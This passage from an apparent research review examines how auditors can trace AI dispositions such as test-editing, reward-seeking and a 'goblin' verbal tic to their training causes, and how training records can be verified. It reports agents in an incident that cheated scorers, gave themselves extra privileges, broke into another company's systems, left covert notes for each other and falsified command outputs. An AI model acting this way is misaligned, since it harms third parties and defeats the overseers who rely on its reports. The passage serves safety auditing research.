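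Other features varied with the training data. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement, and training on insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern. An auditor might use such patterns to infer the kind of training data, but would first need comparison models whose training data is known.

### An invented example with three causes

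Suppose the auditor finds a direction that controls test-editing but no other kind of corner-cutting. Before the inspection, the auditor considered a grader bug, contaminated demonstrations and a character learned in pretraining equally likely. The numbers here are invented. The auditor puts the probability of finding such a narrow direction at 0.8 if the cause was a bug, 0.7 if it was demonstrations, and only 0.1 if it was a pretraining character, because a general tendency to cut corners should affect more than tests.

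Bayes' rule multiplies each cause's prior probability by the probability of the finding given that cause, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1.

| Cause | Prior | Probability of the finding | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader bug | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.50 |
| Contaminated demonstrations | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.233 | 0.44 |
| Pretraining character | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.06 |

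The finding nearly rules out the pretraining character but barely separates the other two causes, whose odds change from 1:1 to 8:7. It would take 23 independent findings of the same strength to reach odds of 19:1 in favour of the bug, and further tests of the same direction would not be independent.

Whether the pretraining character is nearly ruled out also depends on the priors. If other models with the same base also edit tests, the auditor might start with a prior of 0.8 for the character and 0.1 each for the bug and the demonstrations. The posteriors would be 0.35 for the character, 0.35 for the bug and 0.30 for the demonstrations.

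The auditor also has to justify the values 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, ideally by training models with known causes. If eight of ten models with the bug and seven of ten with the demonstrations had the direction, the auditor still couldn't tell which cause produces it more often. The calculation assumes that exactly one cause was responsible, which would have been wrong for the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment.

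Wang and colleagues studied cheating taught by a flawed grader and cheating taught by demonstrations. A model from OpenAI's o3-mini family learned to cheat about 80% of the time when trained on programming tasks with a grader that missed changes to the unit tests. With a stricter grader, the same model attempted to cheat almost 0% of the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples that changed or skipped unit tests, or wrote the expected answers into the code. Both cheating models were more deceptive about tools they could not use, and more willing to remove safety checks, than their honest counterparts. An auditor could not have told from these wider effects whether a grader or demonstrations had taught the cheating. But the two models had different bases, so the experiment does not show whether the two causes would leave different traces in the same model.

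Checkpoints might separate the causes better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers can use them to choose between competing explanations. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares the main direction of the weight updates at two checkpoints. The similarity was about 0.8 in a run without reward hacking and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with it. This comparison could help show that the habit arose during reinforcement learning, but one pair of runs is weak evidence.

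An auditor with a list of candidate datasets could also search them for data capable of producing the disposition. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes methods that use a persona's direction to find fine-tuning data that would give a model that persona. The auditor would still have to establish that the developer used the data.

### Reading the reward from the weights

If an auditor could calculate the rewards from the weights, they could look for the grader bug directly. The best case is reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model from which this stage of training started. Training then tries to maximize

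average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref).

Here π stands for the probabilities that the trained model gives to replies, and π_ref for those of the reference model. KL measures how far apart they are, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective satisfies

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

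r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this relation to train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. An auditor who has both sets of weights and β can use it in reverse to calculate the difference in reward between any two replies to the same prompt, because the last term depends only on the prompt and cancels out.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the reference model repairs the code in 30% of its attempts at a task, edits the tests in 2% and fails in 68%. A correct grader gives repairs a score of 1 and everything else 0, while a buggy one also gives 1 for edited tests.

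| Outcome | Reference model | Optimum with the correct grader | Optimum with the buggy grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the code | 30% | 76.0% | 72.8% |
| Edits the tests | 2% | 0.7% | 4.9% |
| Fails | 68% | 23.3% | 22.3% |

For the agent trained with the buggy grader, β log(π/π_ref) is 0.44 for repairs, 0.44 for edited tests and −0.56 for failures. The auditor can conclude that edited tests earned the same reward as repairs, and 1 more than failures. For the agent trained with the correct grader, the values are 0.46, −0.54 and −0.54, so edited tests earned the same reward as failures. In this ideal case, the auditor can therefore identify the bug from the weights.

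The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The auditor has the reference model's weights and knows β. Without β, they can rank the rewards but not measure the differences.
- The developer used this penalty and one unchanging reward function, and no later training altered the model.
- The model is able to represent the optimum, and training reached it exactly.
- Training covered every possible reply.
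- The outcome of an attempt depends only on what the agent does.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a version of the result under similar conditions and warns that it can fail when an agent uses tools that behave randomly. No developer can sample every possible reply from a language model, so in practice the auditor has to assume that training covered the replies that matter.

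Even if all the assumptions hold, the term β log Z(x) remains unknown. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent reward functions have the same optimal model, so inspecting the weights cannot show whether a grader gave an extra point to every reply on certain tasks.

For an agent that works in many steps, the formula gives the total reward for an attempt but not how that reward was divided among the steps. Suppose every attempt begins by opening a file. A grader could give a reward of 1 when the tests pass, or give 1 when the agent opens the file and subtract 1 if the tests fail, and the totals would be the same. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that a related kind of reward can be recovered up to a constant from an agent's behaviour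 in sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, which set how much less later rewards count. An auditor with one finished agent may not have either kind of evidence.

If the agent always takes the best action, its behaviour reveals even less, because it shows which action is best but not by how much (*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) tried to reconstruct the reward functions of language models with 70 million and 410 million weights. Some reconstructions distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences much as the real reward function did, but different reward functions could fit the same or similar behaviour.

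Even in the best case, the formula cannot reveal a grader bug that no attempt triggered. If a correct grader and a buggy one agree on every output the agent produces in training, a run with each grader will end with identical weights, given the same starting weights and seeds.

This could easily happen if the agent almost never edits tests to begin with. The formula would still assign a reward to edited tests, but that reward would only reflect how training on other attempts had changed the probability of editing tests.

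A bug in the training environment that never affected a reward cannot have caused the agent's habit, so an explanation of the habit can leave it out. But an auditor who concluded from the weights that the environment had no bugs could be wrong, and the next model trained in it might find and exploit one.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers plant a disposition in a model, train the model to hide it, and ask other people to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with a model that had learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer. One was that reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate. The model exploited these supposed preferences, and further training taught it never to admit this.

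*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams investigating a model found its hidden objective. Wang and colleagues add that some teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the behaviour and then traced it to the training data. Those teams needed access to the data as well as the model, so their success does not show that the weights alone were enough to find the behaviour's origin.

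The game also illustrates how someone can find a disposition and still misjudge its cause. The biases in the game were fictional, and the researchers had planted the model's belief that reward models favour chocolate in recipes. An auditor who discovered that the model adds chocolate because of this belief could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had been trained with a reward model that had this bias.

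An auditor can find some of these biases with less information. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens that a fine-tuned model favours more than the original does. On an open version of the game's model, based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. These tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, one of which was writing expected test answers into code. They taught each behaviour to some models with 3,000 demonstrations mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations, and to others with 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Both methods worked, so a model can learn to cheat on tests from documents that describe it doing so, a cause that the invented Bayesian example left out.

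An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to name each model's behaviour. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. Its best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations were less useful. On models trained on documents, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the training to conceal the behaviour was weaker, but slightly lowered it when that training was stronger.

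For the model that cheated on tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent failed to work out the behaviour from them. In another case, a tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The users it wrote claimed to work at Anthropic, which reflected the training data and led the agent to discover that the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Outputs can therefore contain hints about the training data, but the agent only had to name the behaviour, so these success rates do not measure how well it could find a cause. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that results with planted behaviours may not apply to behaviours that arise naturally.

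### What the agent is disposed to do

An auditor has to know what the disposition is before looking for its cause. An agent might edit tests from a narrow habit, or because it does whatever it believes its grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. Their *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that always adds a command to skip difficult tests, and so collects reward without reasoning about the grader. A few demonstrations might explain that habit, whereas reward-seeking could develop over many environments that have no demonstrations of test-editing.

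The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a test to measure reward-seeking. They fine-tune two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite claims. One copy learns that the grader rewards a certain behaviour while the developer or user prefers the alternative, and the other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it.

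They use documents because models may disbelieve such claims in a prompt or recognize them as a test.

In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then cannot finish without it. A late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training, broke its promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise 9% of the time, a gap of 78 percentage points. The rates for an earlier checkpoint were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. Both rates were well below the earlier checkpoint's rate before it learned from the documents, probably because the documents made honesty more prominent, so the gap is more informative than either rate.

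As a check, the researchers tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. On a question of coding style, the average gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 points after the training. The gap changed much less for a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5.

An auditor could run this test with only the final weights, because it involves fine-tuning copies of the model. If the agent that edits tests had a large gap, searching its data for demonstrations of edited tests might miss the cause. But a large gap would not prove that reinforcement learning had produced it. Højmark and colleagues could connect reward-seeking to reinforcement learning because they had checkpoints and saw the gap grow on several tasks. They did not identify which environments or rewards were responsible.

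### Claims and the evidence they need

With only the final weights, an auditor of the agent that edits tests can support claims such as these:

- The agent edits tests at a certain rate on a given set of tasks.
- Ablating a particular direction lowers that rate.
- The agent's behaviour depends strongly on what it has learned about its grader.

Other claims require side information:

- The mechanism existed before the last stage of training. This takes the weights from before that stage.
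- The last stage concentrated on a certain subject. This also takes earlier weights, and the traces may be too weak if the data were varied.
- Contaminated demonstrations are a more likely cause than a grader bug. This takes comparison models with known causes.
- Edited tests earned more reward than failures. This takes the reference model's weights, a suitable penalty in training, and enough sampled attempts with edited tests.
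- Reward-seeking increased during reinforcement learning. This takes checkpoints.

Neither the weights nor this side information is enough to support the following claims:

- The agent would not edit tests if the developer had repaired the grader.
- The demonstrations would have produced the habit without the faulty grader.
- The training environment contained no bugs.

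## What training records added in two investigations at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI published two accounts of how it traced unwanted behaviour in its models to their training. One was about a harmless verbal habit, and the other was about a group of agents that broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had the models' weights in both cases but worked mainly from logs.

### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation and staff checked for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since that model's launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The increase was even bigger with GPT-5.4.

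The first clue came from ChatGPT's answers to users. Users could choose a personality called Nerdy, which added a prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy answers were 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy answer had about 78 times as many mentions as the average answer without that personality. The prompt alone might have caused this, since a model told to be playful may mention goblins however it was trained.

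OpenAI then examined outputs that its models had produced during reinforcement learning, along with their reward scores. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, it compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

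OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the preference. The smallest number of datasets that could produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour of creatures. A reward with no preference would favour creatures in 16 or more of 21 datasets only about 1% of the time. The risk of a false alarm is somewhat higher than that, because OpenAI chose this reward after seeing the scores.

Even a slight preference in the reward could have had a large effect. Suppose a model writes eight equally good answers, and the two that mention goblins get a reward of 0.7 while the other six get 0.6. Because the formula for A_i standardizes rewards within each group, this gap of 0.1 has practically the same effect as the gap between success and failure. Real answers differ in other ways, which dilutes the effect, and OpenAI does not state whether it uses this formula. Training would make the word "goblin"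 more common whether the reward favoured the word itself or a playful style that often came with it.

The reward applied only to answers given with the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins and gremlins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training in both conditions and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion. In an invented example, the rate might rise from 1% to 3% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy answers to the rest. It also suggests a feedback loop, in which developers reuse one model's rewarded outputs as supervised fine-tuning examples and the next model learns the habit from them. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and other overused creatures such as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

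| Step | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts after each launch | Production traffic | The habit grew from one model to the next |
| Share of mentions by personality | Production traffic | The Nerdy prompt brought out most of the goblins |
| Outputs with and without creatures | Sampled training outputs and reward scores | The Nerdy reward favoured creatures |
| Mentions during training, with and without the prompt | Sampled training outputs | The habit grew in both conditions |
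| Search for creature words | Fine-tuning data | GPT-5.5 learned from examples that contained them |

None of these steps involved inspecting weights.

### How far the evidence supports the reward as the cause

OpenAI has good evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words, and training on such a reward should make those words more common in Nerdy answers. The evidence that the habit then spread is weaker, because mentions would also have grown in both Nerdy and other answers if something else in training had encouraged them everywhere. The comparison of rewards is some evidence against this, since only one reward stood out, but it does not rule out that demonstrations containing creatures caused the increase.

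A direct test of the Nerdy reward's effect would repeat the training from a checkpoint before OpenAI introduced it, changing the reward to ignore creature words and keeping everything else the same. OpenAI reports no such run. It did remove the reward from later training, but it also filtered creature words out of the training data, and it gives no figures for the result. As with Xiaomi's two remedies for reward hacking, a drop in the rate of creature words would not show which change had worked. The evidence therefore makes the reward a likely contributor but does not establish whether it was necessary or sufficient.

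Mentions of goblins fell in mid-March 2026, when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. This drop doesn't test what in training caused the disposition, because withdrawing a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. If former Nerdy users had then seen goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, that alone would have cut mentions by about 66%.

GPT-5.5 illustrates the difference between prompt and training. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained the creature words. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 also trained with the Nerdy reward. If it did, either the reward or the demonstrations alone might have been enough to produce the habit. OpenAI again changed the deployment first, adding an instruction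 to Codex's prompt that discouraged goblins. Fewer goblins in Codex after that would not show whether the training was sound.

### Training before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks gained unauthorized access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, was less involved.

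OpenAI reviewed millions of attempts from past training and evaluation runs, looking at the models' actions, final outputs and chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes down as it works). It linked three behaviours to training.

| Behaviour | Example from training | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks | An agent had to rebuild a program without seeing it, but got hold of the original and copied it | Rose over the runs that led to the models in the incident |
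| Probing the environment for tools outside the task | An agent gave itself extra privileges to set the time on a post, which its interface did not allow | Rose over part of one run |
| Unauthorized communication between agents | Agents left notes in shared systems, for instance to ask others for answers | Stayed about level overall, but serious cases rose sharply in one run |

The first two examples earned a positive reward, and OpenAI says that training also reinforced the third behaviour. It thinks the communication arose from training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents earned rewards. Faulty tasks also contributed. In May, agents in training runs had faced tasks that depended on files they could not reach. Some tried to get around the restrictions, and one left a note asking other agents for a missing file. The research model was trained while agents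 were exchanging such notes.

These records contain examples of the model that later drove the incident being rewarded in training for the same kinds of behaviour. OpenAI still words its conclusions cautiously, saying that reinforcement "likely" made the idea of an unofficial message board more obvious to the agents and that the later behaviour is "consistent with" the trend in training.

The caution is justified, because a rising rate during training can have several causes. The model may have become better at finding shortcuts it would always have taken, the later tasks may have offered more of them, or the reviewing software may have caught more cases because the model's reasoning became more explicit. OpenAI could have separated some of these explanations by running saved checkpoints on one fixed set of tasks, which takes no retraining. To find out whether the rewards caused the rise,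 it would have had to repeat part of the training with the faulty tasks repaired or with no reward for cheating. OpenAI reports neither comparison.

Comparing the two models does not help much either. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, but it differed from GPT-5.6 Sol in more than one way, and its share also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI had launched.

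According to the report, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. Adding these was a change in deployment, like ending the Nerdy personality. The comparison shows that the behaviour depended strongly on the test conditions, but it does not show how the model acquired it.

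A counterfactual run would also have raised safety concerns, because it would have created new versions of a model that OpenAI had just shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives and moved the checkpoints into restricted storage. Its plans for future models again combine several changes: more safety data in pretraining, stricter filtering of synthetic data and new reward models that penalize misbehaviour.

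### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research to investigate the incident on site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the results of six days of work. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

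With this material, the investigators could describe the disposition in some detail. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined in because they expected it to help other agents too.

The investigation did not cover how this behaviour arose in training, or earlier events in training runs. OpenAI also redacted some information about how it had trained the research model, and the investigators could not run that model, so they could only guess at possible links to training. One researcher mentioned that agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain why they followed requests from strangers. METR also noticed that agents tried to falsify records of their actions but seemed unconcerned that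 a scorer might read their reasoning. They might have learned this through reinforcement learning, since OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, or from a paper about the test.

METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, which METR's staff had not seen before publication. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the statements about rewards and rising rates.

### What the weights would have shown

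Someone who had only the weights of GPT-5.4 could have found the goblin habit by counting words in its answers, and could have discovered that playful prompts made it much stronger. Without an earlier model, they could not have told whether training had strengthened that link or whether any model would respond to such prompts with goblins. With the earlier weights, they could have seen that the habit was new. But even if an inspector could work out the reward for each answer from the weights, they would learn only the total. They might find that goblins had earned extra reward without learning that it came from a reward for a personality.

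Inspecting GPT-5.5 would have been more misleading. It had the habit without the personality, so an inspector would have had little reason to suspect personality training and might have attributed the habit to fantasy writing in the pretraining text.

In the Hugging Face case, an outsider with the weights could have experimented on the model, which METR could not do. They could have given it impossible tasks, varied how long it was allowed to work, and measured how often it cheated. They could also have run the test for reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues developed. They would have missed the improvised communication if they had studied one agent at a time, because it takes several agents and a place to leave notes. An outsider who used only the product's prompt might also have missed the behaviour.

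Even the best of these experiments would not have revealed the faulty training tasks, the rewards for exploiting them, or the rise in serious communication over the run. The outsider might have guessed that reinforcement learning was responsible, but would not have known which tasks to fix.

### Incomplete or false records

An auditor may object that records can be wrong, whereas the weights are the actual product of training. Logs can have gaps, a developer with something to hide can alter them, and the models themselves may interfere. METR found that most of its transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, agents had made a command's output look different from what it really was. These were small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors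 see. Both statements may be true, since a log can accurately record a false output.

A verifier who has the checkpoints can test a claimed training record against them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), set out a way to do this for much less than the cost of repeating the training. The developer hands over the data in order, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints, and the verifier goes through several checks:

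- **Starting weights and data order.** A program computes a random seed from the dataset itself, and the seed fixes both. Changing one character of the data changes the whole order, so a developer cannot easily choose the weights first and then design data to fit them, as some forged logs require.
- **Recent memory.** A language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the verifier calculates M = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d. If the losses are 3.2 and 3.0, M is 0.2. For the data that the developer claims to have used between two checkpoints, M should jump at the second one.
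- **Distance.** The verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and looks for unusual jumps.
- **Retraining.** The verifier repeats the training between two suspicious checkpoints and compares the result with the logged weights. If both moved about 10 units from the earlier checkpoint and ended 0.5 apart, the relative error is 0.05. The verifier accepts errors up to a limit that allows for hardware noise.

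The new checks use about 1% of the data and add about 1.3% to the computation needed for the original training, not counting any retraining. Choi and colleagues tested them on a GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on public models with up to 1 billion. The checks could detect invented checkpoints, two training runs joined together, and data the developer falsely claimed to have used.

Secret additions are harder to catch, because the verifier cannot test for examples nobody has mentioned. In trials, adding 50% more data of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more of a different kind, moved the weights far enough to raise suspicion. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small additions can escape detection. A developer might therefore be able to hide a set of examples as small as the cheating demonstrations in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, even if those examples were the decisive cause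 of a disposition.

The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own data during training, so nobody can compute a seed from that data in advance. The central records in both OpenAI investigations came from reinforcement learning, and the method could not have verified them.

### Checking every step

Newer methods create evidence during training. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, add a program that records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, along with a fingerprint of the data. The program signs the entries and links them in a chain so that later changes to the record are visible. It also repeats a random share of the updates to check that they followed the declared procedure.

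If the program checks each update with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of k false updates is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p = 0.01, the chance of catching at least one false update is 1% if there is one, 63% if there are 100 and more than 99% if there are 500. In trials that repeated 1% of the updates, Liu and Sharma detected both added and missing data almost every time once the amounts were large enough to poison a model. They report that Choi and colleagues' method could not reliably detect additions. Liu and Sharma's system increased the training time of a model with 2 billion weights by at most 19%. Its fast version depends on the developer being unable to tamper with the recording program.

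Their experiments covered language-model training on fixed text. In principle, the same checks could cover a reinforcement learning update, with the attempts and rewards as its data. But an update correctly computed from a false reward would still pass, so someone would also have to verify that the declared grader had produced the rewards.

In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at Gensyn removed hardware noise by pretraining a model with 1.6 billion weights using software that performs additions in a fixed order, so that an ordinary laptop and a cluster of graphics cards get identical results, bit for bit. They released the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a tool that lets anyone repeat a step. A verifier then needs no tolerance for error, and most forged logs depend on that tolerance. Training cost about five times as much as with standard software. For companies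 that want to keep their data private, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of which batches and updates went into fine-tuning.

### Why a verified record does not name the cause

If a verifier had confirmed every step of GPT-5.5's training, including the rewards, OpenAI's claims about what the training contained would be certain. The verifier would know how many demonstrations mentioned goblins and how each reward had scored them, but not how often the model would have mentioned goblins without those demonstrations.

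Donaghy and colleagues ran into this problem with a model whose training they could reproduce exactly. About 2,000 steps into an early run, the gradients in the first part of the network grew enormously while the rest trained normally. They had complete records, but they found the cause by changing one component at a time. The instability disappeared when they replaced the layers that round weights to 8-bit numbers, but not when they replaced the attention software, the order of additions, the data sampler or the learning rate.

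That substitution changed so much at once that it could only narrow the search. The researchers suspected the spacing between the rounded values, which the model had been adjusting during training. When they instead recalculated the spacing from the current weights at every step, the gradients stayed stable and the researchers could keep the 8-bit layers. The training records still helped with these experiments because the researchers could use them to keep everything else the same. Because the runs were exactly reproducible, hardware noise could not explain a difference between two of them, but a single pair of runs is not enough to tell whether another seed would have behaved the same way.
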